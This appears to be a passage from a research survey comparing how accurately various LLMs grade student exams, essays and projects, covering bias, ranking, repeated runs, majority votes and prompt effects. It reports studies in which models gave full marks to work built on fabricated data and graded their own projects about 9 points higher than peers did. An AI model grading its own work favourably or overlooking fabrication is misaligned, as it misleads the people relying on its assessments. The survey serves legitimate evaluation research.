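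*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), also in the table, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on handwritten computer graphics exams at a Saudi university. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming agents. The study tested only one model, so it can't compare families. But OPRAISE used the same version of Claude on its psychology essays, so the two results together show how that model behaves in different settings.

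MAE and bias are percentages of the full scale, except for the discrete mathematics exam, where MAE is in points of the exam total. A dash means the study gives no figure for that model.

| Study | Scale and reference grade | Model | Exact agreement | MAE | Signed bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education* | Rubric total, human consensus | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | 0.66–0.67 |
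| Zhao and colleagues | 0–10, one instructor | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 12.2% | +0.6% | 0.82 |
| | | DeepSeek V3.2 | – | 13.9% | −5.5% | 0.81 |
| | | Qwen-flash (July 2025) | – | 16.1% | +12.8% | 0.79 |
| *Beyond Grading Accuracy* | 0–40, teaching assistants | GLM 4.7 | 89% of criteria | 8.1% | −4.5% | 0.80 |
| | | Mistral 24B | 85–89% | 8.3% | – | 0.78 |
| | | Gemma 3 27B | 85–89% | 8.7% | −0.7% | 0.74 |
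| | | MiniMax-M2.1 | 85–89% | 8.9% | – | 0.76 |
| | | DeepSeek V3.2 | 85–89% | 9.2% | −6.7% | 0.78 |
| | | Qwen3 80B | 85–89% | 10.9% | −8.7% | 0.72 |
| Sapkota and Murshed, lenient prompt | Total of seven questions, human graders | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% of questions | 8.0 points | – | 0.34 |
| | | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15% | 8.2 points | – | 0.20 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11.1 points | – | 0.46 |
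| | | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 22% | 11.3 points | – | 0.45 |
| | | GPT-5.5 Pro | 17% | 11.8 points | – | 0.41 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 13.8 points | – | 0.44 |
| Schaus and Ronval | 0–20, 0–40 or 0–50, official marks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 4.7–7.1% | −3.4 to +1.1% | 0.92–0.97 |
| | | GLM-5.3 Flash | – | 6.0–12.8% | −0.7 to +9.7% | 0.77–0.93 |
| AlGhamdi | 0–20, the course teacher, 20 papers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55–65% on open questions | 4.3% | +3.4% | 0.97 |
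| Alexander | 0–100, teaching assistants | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 13.9% | −10.2% | 0.69 |
| | | Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | – | 14.0% | −6.3% | 0.46 |
| | | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 22.3% | −21.3% | 0.71 |
| | | GLM-5.3 Flash | – | 27.7% | −26.9% | 0.68 |
| | | GPT-6 Luna | – | 41.0% | −40.9% | 0.70 |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 41.4% | −41.2% | 0.74 |
| | | GPT-6 Sol | – | 48.1% | −48.1% | 0.61 |

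The rows are only comparable within a study. AlGhamdi's error of 4.3%, for example, comes from an exam in which a quarter of the marks were for multiple-choice questions. It was also calculated after AlGhamdi, the only human grader, reviewed the grades and changed seven of the model's and eleven of the human ones. On 15 other papers from the same exam, Claude had a larger average error (7.3% of the scale) and was more lenient (by 5.9%).

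### Large differences in strictness, small ones in ranking

In most of these studies, the models have similar correlations with the human grades but very different biases. On the sustainability answers, for example, all four models correlated with the consensus at 0.66 to 0.67, but their QWKs ranged from 0.585 to 0.640, so they ranked the students about equally well and differed mainly in how they used the grading scale.

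All the models also fell well short of a perfect grader. The human raters' reliability on these answers was between 0.67 and 0.80, so a perfect grader would have correlated with the reference at 0.82 or more. Agreement was lowest on the criteria for higher-order skills.

In the Spanish study, Qwen-flash's average error was 32% larger than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mostly because Qwen was lenient. A teacher could separate how well a model ranks answers from how strict it is by grading some answers by hand, then shifting and stretching the model's marks to fit. The typical error that remained would be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the model's correlation with the teacher. After this rescaling, Qwen's typical error would be only about 7% larger than Gemini's.

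The data science projects are a more extreme case. The largest average error was 3.5 times the smallest, but after rescaling the largest typical error would be only 1.3 times the smallest. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-largest error before rescaling but would have the smallest afterward, because its marks had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 would go from the second-smallest error to the largest.

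Haiku's marks were close to the teaching assistants' mainly because it marked generously, and a teacher choosing a grader by MAE alone would have ranked it far above Opus. Alexander also planted errors in copies of a finished project. One copy passed off random numbers as downloaded measurements. The rules required a mark of 0 for this, which the other six models gave, but Haiku gave full marks.

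It is less clear why the other models were so severe. They marked the students' projects without a record of whether the code ran. The teaching assistants may also have been generous to students who were new to programming, but the study has no human–human baseline to settle the question. With 56 projects, Opus's correlation of 0.74 could plausibly be anything from 0.59 to 0.84, so apart from Haiku's low figure, the differences in ranking may be due to chance.

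Models sometimes also differ in how well they rank answers. On the Belgian trigonometry exam, the correlation with the official marks was 0.92 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.77 for GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Even after rescaling, GLM's typical error would be about 60% larger than Gemini's. Schaus and Ronval point out that trigonometry problems can be solved in many valid ways, so a grader has to tell a legitimate substitution from a wrong sign. In calculus, GLM tended to give credit for steps that merely looked like the right formula, and adjusting the final marks cannot correct such mistakes.

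Rescaling also fails when a model's strictness varies within a course. DeepSeek V3.2's marks for the Spanish answers were 0.55 points too low on average, but they were 1.16 points too low on software architecture and 0.32 points too high on Spring Boot, a tool for building web services. As with the Estonian essays, a correction that improves the marks for one group of answers would worsen them for another.

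### Whether strictness belongs to the family

DeepSeek 3.2 graded too strictly on two very different kinds of material, by 5.5% of the scale on the Spanish answers and by 6.7% on the class diagrams. This surprising consistency is some evidence that strictness is characteristic of a model family. If it were, a school could look up how strict a family is and correct for it.

Other families are less consistent in how strictly they grade. One Qwen model was the most lenient on the Spanish answers, while another was the strictest on the class diagrams, where its marks were too low 5.6 times as often as they were too high.

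Claude Opus 4.6 erred in opposite directions in two studies. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, all three models marked too low, and Opus 4.6 was the strictest at all three universities. On the Saudi exam, it was too generous by 3.4% of the scale. Whether Claude or GPT is stricter also varies between studies. AlGhamdi cites a 2025 study of 4,315 school essays by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT models were stricter than Claude models, the opposite of the result at the British universities.

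Gemini comes closest to showing the same tendency across studies, with marks that are neither strict nor lenient. It had almost no bias on the Spanish answers, the least bias of the three models at the British universities and at most 3.4% on the Belgian exams. On the data science projects it was too strict by 10 points, but five of the other six models were stricter. The pattern doesn't hold for school exams. Gemini 1.5 Pro was by far the most biased model on the Estonian grade 9 essays, and the most neutral models on the GCSE essays came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

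Grading bias depends on the prompt as well as the model. On Habibullah and colleagues' computer vision exam, GLM-4-32B graded an average of 9.4 points too low with a strict prompt and 5.0 points too high with a lenient one, on a 35-point scale. Calling a model strict therefore describes only how it graded a particular set of answers with a particular prompt.

### No stable order of accuracy

Three comparisons from autumn 2026 include both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, so they can show whether a ranking of the two holds across different sets of answers. In all four subjects of the Belgian exams, Gemini had the smaller average error and GLM gave the higher marks. On the data science projects, Gemini again had the smaller error, but GLM's marks averaged about 17 points out of 100 lower than Gemini's. The two models ranked the projects equally well. On Vals AI's benchmark of handwritten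 mathematics, GLM scored slightly higher than Gemini.

The discrete mathematics exam shows that the order can also depend on the measure. Sapkota and Murshed ran six versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' chat products, first with a strict prompt and then with one that allowed more partial credit. Different models came first on different measures:

- GPT-5.5 Thinking had the smallest average error on single questions, 1.87 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.88) and GPT-5.5 Pro (1.89) were practically level with it.
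- Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on exam totals.
- GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest average correlation with the human marks on single questions, at 0.56.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro with the strict prompt had the highest correlation on exam totals, at 0.58. With the lenient prompt, its error on totals fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points, but so did its correlation, to 0.34.

GPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally accurate on single questions, but Gemini was 3.3 points more accurate on totals, probably because its errors on different questions more often cancelled out. GPT's average error on the total was 86% of the sum of its average errors on the seven questions, compared with 61% for Gemini. GPT must therefore usually have erred in the same direction on most of a student's answers.

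None of the six models graded this exam well. No model's exact agreement with the human marks averaged more than 22% across the questions, and on the second question Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human mark for only 2 of the 28 students with either prompt. The human totals spanned about 30 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 7.5 if they were roughly normally distributed. The smallest root mean squared error of any model was 10.7, so giving every student the class average would probably have been more accurate. Errors in the human marks could explain some of the disagreement, but Sapkota and Murshed had no second set of marks to check them against.

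Too few students took the exam to establish a ranking of the models. The highest correlation on total scores was 0.58, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.78.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the worst model at ranking these students, with a correlation on totals of 0.01 with the strict prompt and 0.20 with the lenient one. But it was the best model on GCSE maths, where it agreed with the examiners about as well as they agreed with each other. I doubt that discrete mathematics explains the difference. The chat product couldn't handle the full file of answers, so the researchers split the file into three parts. The product may have matched some marks to the wrong students, which would explain correlations near zero, but this is only a guess. Comparing models through chat products tests how the products handle files as well as how the models grade.

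### The SAGE ranking

The most recent ranking is *SAGE*, which Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, updated on November 19, 2026. The benchmark uses scans of handwritten undergraduate work in partial differential equations, linear algebra and computer science. Each rubric lists possible deductions, such as 2 points for a simplification error, and the model being tested decides which ones apply. Another model, GPT-5, then compares these decisions with an answer key.

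The score is the average of two shares:

score = (share of real errors that the model catches + share of inapplicable deductions that it leaves alone) / 2

Vals AI calls this class-balanced accuracy. About 87% of the deductions on the lists don't apply to a given piece of work, so a grader that never deducted anything would be right about 87% of the time but score only 50%, because it would catch no errors. A grader that caught 85% of the real errors and wrongly applied 3% of the other deductions would score (85 + 97) / 2, or 91%, about the same as the leading model. A model that scores 91% may give far fewer than 91% of students the right mark, because the score measures decisions about individual deductions rather than exact agreement on marks.

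The ranking covers 30 models, and the table gives the highest and lowest results for eight of their developers.

| Developer | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 91.3% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, 90.5% | GPT-6 Luna, 83.4% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 89.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, 79.5% |
| Z.AI | GLM 5.3 Flash, 89.3% | only one model |
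| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Plus, 89.2% | Qwen 3.8 Max, 81.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7, 88.7% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 74.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 85.4% | only one model |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5, 72.0% | Mistral Small 4, 59.2% |

The best models from the top five developers are within 2.2 points of each other. Four of these developers have more than one model in the ranking, and each of the four has a gap of more than 2.2 points between its best and worst models. Among these five companies, a teacher's choice of model therefore matters more than the choice of company. Mistral is the exception, because even its better model is far behind.

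Small changes can also alter the order at the top. Linear algebra counts for 30% of the score but contains only 27 real errors, so catching one more adds nearly 0.6 points to the overall score. Catching two more would move GPT-6.1 Sol from second place to first. The wording of the prompt matters even more. Vals AI reran five models with an extra instruction not to give students the benefit of the doubt. Scores moved by up to 4.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is tenth in the published ranking, overtook GPT-6.1 Sol.

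According to Vals AI, all ten leading models err on the lenient side, because the share of real errors they miss is larger than the share of correct work they penalise. Their marks could still be too low, because there are nearly seven times as many chances to penalise correct work as to miss an error. Out of 1,000 decisions, a model that missed 12% of the real errors and wrongly applied 5% of the other deductions would miss about 16 errors and make about 44 unjustified deductions. If all deductions were worth the same, its marks would be too low on average. Opus 5.5 can therefore be "lenient" on SAGE but strict by the signed bias that other studies use.

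### Open-weight and closed models

A university can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending students' work to another company. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on the task. On SAGE, the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash came fifth, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and its whole run cost $1.55 compared with $69.08 for Opus. In Alexander's study, GLM and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the projects about as well as most of the closed models did.

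Open-weight models also compared well with proprietary ones on the class diagrams, though the comparison is less direct. In earlier work on the same diagrams, grades from OpenAI's o1-mini and a Claude Sonnet model had correlations above 0.76 with the teaching assistants' grades, and four of the six open-weight models in *Beyond Grading Accuracy* reached that level. But the newer study also improved the prompt and the program that described the diagrams, so its results don't reflect the models alone.

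The strongest evidence that open-weight models grade less accurately comes from the Belgian exams. GLM's average error was 26% larger than Gemini's in geometry and more than twice as large in calculus. In calculus, GLM's marks would have changed the pass or fail result for 23% of candidates, compared with 11% for Gemini's. Some of those changes would have corrected human mistakes. Schaus and Ronval checked the papers with the largest disagreements and found several where a human grader had clicked the wrong box, for example giving full marks to a blank answer. These mistakes affect both models' figures, so they don't explain why GLM did worse.

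This compares one open-weight model with one closed model, both small, fast versions. It shows that GLM-5.3 Flash was a poor choice for marking long calculations, but it can't show that open-weight models in general are.

### Small and large models

Larger, more expensive models don't reliably grade more accurately. Size made little difference in the GCSE study. On SAGE, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and only 1.5 points below Opus 5.5, at about a seventeenth of Opus's cost. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored lower than Qwen 3.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model.

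Results for OpenAI's models conflict. GPT-6.1 Sol was seven points ahead of the smaller GPT-6 Luna on SAGE. But on the data science projects, Luna's grades correlated more strongly with the teaching assistants' grades than GPT-6 Sol's did, and had a smaller error. Luna's advantage over GPT-6 Sol could be due to chance, since there were only 56 projects.

Grading probably still gets much worse below some minimum model size or quality. Mistral Small 4 scored only nine points above a grader that never deducts anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, which missed the fabricated data, is also a small model, but it is from an older generation than Opus 5.5, the model it was compared with, so its failure could be due to age as much as size.

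### Older and newer models

Agreement with human graders doesn't rise steadily from one model generation to the next, at least on essays. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of GPT and Meta's open-weight Llama on two sets of ASAP school essays and on DREsS, a collection of essays by undergraduates learning English. The table gives each model's QWK with a human rater, using the first of the two raters for ASAP.

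| Model | ASAP set 1 (1–6) | ASAP set 7 (0–12) | DREsS (3–15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Second human rater | 0.72 | 0.72 | – |

Llama 4 Scout was the best model on DREsS but did worse than both of its predecessors on the school essays. GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 on two of the three sets. Both newer models are small for their generations, so these results don't isolate the effect of generation. The low QWKs also understate how well the models judged essays. Llama 3 correlated with the first rater at 0.57 on ASAP set 1, nearly twice its QWK of 0.30, so much of its disagreement came from how it used the scale.

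Most results in this section predate today's models. The four models in the sustainability study date from 2024, and most of those that graded the Spanish answers and the class diagrams date from 2025. Models current in mid-2026 graded the discrete mathematics exam. Only Schaus and Ronval, Alexander, and Vals AI tested models from autumn 2026, and none included Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, which Alexander left out because of the cost. Low agreement in the older studies is therefore weak evidence about what the best current models can do. However, differences in strictness have not shrunk with newer models. The widest gap in the main table, almost 42 points out of 100 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol, comes from one of the newest studies.

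## Repeated runs, majority votes and agreement among models

A single grade from an LLM can be wrong by chance, so many researchers run a model several times, or use several models, and keep the most frequent grade. The high agreement they often report can mean that one model gave the same grade each time, that different models gave the same grade, or that a model gave the same grade as people did. Only agreement with people is direct evidence of accuracy, because a program that gave every essay a 12 would also agree perfectly with itself and with any copy of itself.

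### Marking the same paper again

At first sight, models differ widely in how consistently they mark the same answers. Hedlund, in *Evidence for Why You Shouldn't Use AI for Marking and Assessment*, sat a GCSE history paper on medicine, scanned the answers, and had three models each mark them 100 times. The last column is an estimate that assumes the marks are roughly normally distributed.

| Model | Average mark out of 52 | Lowest and highest | Typical gap between two runs |
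|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.0 | 21–35 | about 3 marks |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9 | 22–31 | about 2 marks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.2 | 20–28 | about 2 marks |

Claude's marks ranged from the edge of grade 3 to grade 7, by Hedlund's estimate of the grade boundaries. This wide range depends entirely on the highest and lowest marks from 100 runs. A typical gap of two or three marks is 4% to 6% of the paper. Alexander found similar variation when models marked the same data science project three times, with scores that differed by almost 4 percentage points on average.

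In the OPRAISE study, by contrast, Claude and Gemini repeated their marks exactly on at least 98% of essays. Hedlund gives neither the prompt nor the settings, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but there are several candidates:

- Temperature. Alexander left it at each model's default, and Hedlund may have done the same.
- The number of marks in a total. A paper's total changes whenever the mark for any question changes, while OPRAISE's models gave one mark per essay. Hedlund's spread seemed to come mostly from the essay-style questions.
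- The scan, which a model may read slightly differently each time.
- The steps of the scale. If a model uses only marks such as 62, 65 and 68, small changes in its judgement don't show.

Temperature alone can't explain the differences between models. In the early Finnish comparison, even at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 gave the same grade in all ten runs for only 19% of answers.

Repeated marking also did not bring the models into agreement. Claude's average over 100 runs was nearly four marks higher than Gemini's. The paper had no human mark to compare them with, so nobody can tell which was closer.

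A highly consistent model isn't necessarily a good grader either. In Alexander's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical scores all three times to 33% of the final projects, more than any other model, largely because it gave so many of them full marks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) similarly found that, on science questions with known answers, GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than a smaller model.

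### What a majority vote can remove

The table shows how often a majority vote would be right if a model graded each answer pass or fail and its errors on different runs were independent.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 21 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 30% | 16% | 3% |

Majority voting helps on answers that the model usually grades correctly and hurts on answers that it usually grades incorrectly. Suppose a single run has a 90% chance of correctly grading each of 60 answers and a 30% chance on each of another 40. On average, a single run grades 66 of the 100 correctly, and so does a majority vote of five runs. A majority vote of 21 runs gives much more repeatable grades but gets only 61 right.

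Averaging marks has a similar limit. If a model is two marks too strict and its marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of three, its root mean squared error is 3.6 marks for one run and 2.4 for the mean of five. More runs can't reduce the error below two marks. This may be why using five runs on the Finnish geography exam raised exact agreement only from 20.2% to 22.7%.

Using different models can remove more error, provided that they go wrong on different answers. If k models have equally large errors, and the errors of any two correlate at c, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent graders:

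equivalent number of independent graders = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With 18 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. The other 16 models add almost nothing.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors among models that judged which of two texts was better. Mixtures of leading commercial models and open-weight models gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes of the combinations it tested. Rewording the prompt may be a poor substitute for using a different model. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work in which varied prompts did not raise the maximum accuracy of voting, because the errors stayed correlated.

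### Eighteen models and their own consensus

Jukiewicz's September 2025 study shows how much the choice of reference can matter. It used 6,081 answers to programming tasks, collected over four years of an introductory course for cognitive science students in Poland. The possible grades were 0, 0.5 and 1. Eighteen models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI graded every answer. Jukiewicz compared each model's grades first with the teachers' grades and then with the grade the models gave most often to each answer.

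The measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement. It falls when two graders rank the answers differently or when one is stricter than the other. The table lists seven of the models.

| Grader | Average grade | ICC with teachers | ICC with the models' most frequent grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.73 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
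| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Every model was stricter than the teachers, who gave full marks to 63% of answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was clearly the most lenient model, followed by GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek Reasoner were the strictest. According to the paper's text, the GPT-5 models gave mostly full marks, but in its table GPT-5 gave 48% of answers a score of 0 and only 30% full marks.

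No model had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) above 0.47 with the teachers' grades. When the reference was the models' most frequent grade instead, 12 of the 18 models had an ICC above 0.8, and Haiku fell from first place to second from last.

Haiku's first place seems to come from its leniency. Each model's ICC, combined with the published averages and standard deviations, gives the ordinary correlation between its grades and the teachers'. This correlation is about 0.49 for both Haiku and GPT-5, and between 0.48 and 0.51 for 13 of the 18 models. But strictness doesn't explain all the disagreement with the teachers. Even though GPT-5 and the teachers gave 0, 0.5 and 1 in different proportions, their grades could have correlated at 0.67 if both had ranked the answers in the same order.

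Measuring models against their own consensus inflates their apparent accuracy, because each model helps to set that consensus. If three graders toss coins to pass or fail each answer, each will match the majority 75% of the time. The effect shrinks as the number of graders grows, and with 17 the figure is 60%.

With 18 models voting, a model's own vote therefore affects the consensus less than the votes of similar models do. Eight of the 18 came from OpenAI, and the grades of GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions correlated with one another at about 0.80 to 0.89. GPT-4.1 mini came closest to a consensus that included the votes of seven other OpenAI models. Comparing each model with the majority grade from other developers' models would be fairer, though it wouldn't remove errors that all the developers' models share.

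### Whether the teachers or the models were wrong

Jukiewicz offers two explanations for the results. The consensus of 18 models may be more reliable than one teacher's grade, because teachers can be tired, inattentive or too kind. Or the models may misunderstand the same things, so that their consensus repeats the same mistakes.

Evidence from other courses suggests that human graders miss errors. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) compared a human grader with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four homework assignments. Both models graded more strictly than the human, and a question-by-question check showed that this was mostly because the human had overlooked real errors.

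A model can also correctly identify an error but deduct too much for it. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), teaching assistants often disagreed with each other because one had missed a mistake. The model often found the mistakes but graded them more harshly, and it penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to omit. On one part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 93% of solutions, while the model agreed with either group on only 33%. The model and the assistants differed there in how many points they deducted for a mistake, not because either had misread the work.

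The best evidence that models share errors comes from a study in which they diagnosed students' mistakes rather than graded answers. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classify 100 student responses from online maths tutoring. The categories included a slip in calculation, a gap in understanding, and too little information to tell. Two people labelled the same responses independently, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

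| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.76–0.78 |
| One model with the agreed human labels | 0.52–0.60 |
| Majority vote of the models with the agreed human labels | 0.57 |
| One human with the other, before discussion | 0.59 |

The majority vote did no better than the best single model. When the models were wrong, they tended to diagnose a gap in understanding. People judged that 21 of the 100 cases contained too little information, while each model did so for only 9 or 10. In one case the recording cut out in the middle of a student's division, and all three models still diagnosed a gap in understanding.

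The human labels were uncertain too, since the two raters agreed only moderately at first. But random human error wouldn't produce such a consistent lean. Part of the lean may come from the prompt, because all three models received the same definitions and 17 examples.

High agreement among Jukiewicz's models is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right. Independent experts could find out by regrading a random sample of the answers without seeing any earlier grade. The sample should include answers on which teachers and models agreed, because both can be wrong together. If the experts mostly agreed with the models where teachers and models differed, the teachers' grades would be the main problem.

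Running the students' programs would also be a cheaper check. Jukiewicz defines a correct answer as a program that runs as expected and passes all test conditions, so test runs would settle many of the disputes over full marks, though not how much credit a partly working program deserves.

A second model is a poor replacement for the independent experts. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams that students took by chatting with an LLM. Claude Fable 5 regraded 40 attempts blind, matching the original grade on 35% of them and coming within one level on 80%. It gave the top grade to 2 students, while the original grader, GPT-5.2, had given it to 20. The researchers repeated the regrading with GPT-5.2 and traced the gap to the procedure rather than to a difference between the models. The original grader had built up its grade turn by turn, while the regraders read the whole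 conversation at once.

### The same order, different marks

In Alexander's main experiment, the graders again produced similar rankings but differed in strictness. Seven models wrote data science projects, each with code and a short paper, and all seven graded the projects against a 26-item rubric. The projects were not student answers, but Alexander could use them to compare many graders on the same work.

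Six of the seven graders ranked the projects similarly, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was erratic. The average mark still varied widely, from 55% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku. A vote among such graders would give a fairly stable ranking, but how high the marks were would depend on which models voted.

The correlations are probably higher than they would be for student answers to one exam question, because the projects varied so much in quality that they were easy to rank. Some were excellent, while others didn't run or earned 0 for using made-up data. The University of Cambridge's OPRAISE report found that all the models tested agreed on the degree class for real essays only 56% of the time.

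Models also favoured their own work, grading their final projects about 9 percentage points higher on average than the other six models did. General leniency can't explain this average, because a lenient model's high grades for other models' projects offset its high grades for its own. Leniency does affect the figures for individual models, which ranged from Haiku grading its own work 37 points higher than the other models did to Opus grading its own 7 points lower.

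Some of this favouritism may occur because a model misses the same faults when grading as it does when writing. Haiku often presented invented data as real, and it gave its own first drafts an average of 54%, while Opus gave them an average of 2%.

Nearly all the graders missed some other faults. When Alexander put a false main finding in the headline of a good project, the project's average mark fell only from 95% to 92%, and two models still gave it 100%. The rubric may not have allowed a large deduction, but an average of 92% from seven graders would have reassured most readers.

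### Sending doubtful answers to people

Repeated runs can also flag grades that may be wrong. If a model gives an answer different grades on different runs, a person can grade that answer instead. This works only to the extent that wrong grades vary more between runs than right ones.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B label short science answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection, ten times each. The program kept the most frequent label if enough runs agreed and otherwise left the answer for a person. The researchers raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%, at which point all ten runs had to agree.

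| Labels | Share of answers the model graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two (correct or incorrect) | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% → 54.0% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

The five labels are kinds of answer, such as "contradictory" or "irrelevant", rather than points on a scale, so a wrong label can't be within one point of the correct one.

These figures put the model's accuracy at about 52% on the extra two-label answers that the stricter rule sent to people. That is no better than a coin toss, so those answers did need checking. With five labels, the rule sent two fifths of the answers to people, and the model had already labelled about 53% of them correctly, compared with 64% of the answers it kept. Even when all ten runs agreed, the label was wrong more than a third of the time.

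Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, had more success by combining different models. Their system, SURE, graded the work of 46 students in a programming course for psychologists in Amsterdam. The 130 questions included coding exercises and open questions, each scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Up to four of the researchers graded each answer, and the reference was their most frequent score. In a tie, any of the tied scores counted as correct.

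In the main experiment, three small OpenAI models scored each answer 20 times. SURE took the most frequent score and flagged it if fewer than 70% of the runs gave that score. The researchers simulated human review by replacing each flagged score with one from a randomly chosen human grader. They set the 70% threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

On the first assignment, voting alone raised the estimated chance that GPT-4.1 nano gave the right score from about 80% to 83%. It also reduced the models' tendency to mark too low but didn't remove it. After human review on the other four assignments, the three models together were right on about 93% of answers, compared with 91% to 95% for the individual human graders. GPT-4.1 nano alone reached only 78%, because it repeated many of its wrong scores too consistently across runs for the rule to flag them.

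The researchers also tried larger models and ran each one seven times. The next table shows how many of the 46 students received a course grade within the range of the human graders' grades. Korthals and colleagues measured the human work by grading time, not by the number of answers.

| Grader | One run | Majority vote | Vote and human review | Human grading time still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
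| GPT-5 | 34 (74%) | 36 (78%) | 40 (87%) | about 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (11%) | 8 (17%) | 18 (39%) | about 15% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0 | 0 | 6 (13%) | about 50% |
| All three together | – | 11 (24%) | 44 (96%) | about 60% |

Without help, GPT-5's grades after voting were at most 0.6 points outside the human range on the Dutch ten-point scale. Korthals and colleagues suggest that models like it might make human review unnecessary. That may be right for this course, but GPT-5 was also consistent when it was wrong, so the rule flagged few of its errors.

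Adding two much weaker models made the majority vote much less accurate but improved the warnings, because the weaker models disagreed with some of GPT-5's confident mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found the same pattern outside grading. When a model keeps repeating an answer, other models disagree with it more if the answer is wrong.

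The 96% is less impressive because people still did about 60% of the grading. The simulated reviewers were also the people whose grades defined the target range, so every replaced score pulled a student's grade towards that range. A fairer test would use new graders for the review and compare SURE with having people review the same amount of work, chosen at random.

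## Experiments that change the prompt, the rubric or the scale

To find out why a grader's marks are wrong, researchers keep the answers fixed and change one part of the grading, such as a sentence in the prompt or the range of marks. Repeating a run without changes shows only how much the marks vary by chance.

### Three sentences about strictness

Habibullah and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, grading the same 570 computer vision exams with 171 combinations of model and settings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the default prompt was the most accurate. On average, its marks differed from the mean of the two human graders' marks by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison slightly favours the model.

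The default prompt described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. Another version replaced that description with three sentences and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. One sentence described the model as a "HARSH teaching assistant", another instructed it to give the lowest score it could defend to any task that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric, and the last was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

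This change made all 17 open-weight models less accurate, and 14 of them had an average error above 8 points. The human marks had a standard deviation of at most about 8 points, so those 14 models were less accurate than a grader that gave every student the class average. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student 0. The number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model, counted in billions in names like "8B") didn't predict how much accuracy a model lost.

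To find the cause, the researchers tested the sentences separately on three models. The table gives the average error in points out of 35. A grader that gives everyone 0 has an error of 26.04.

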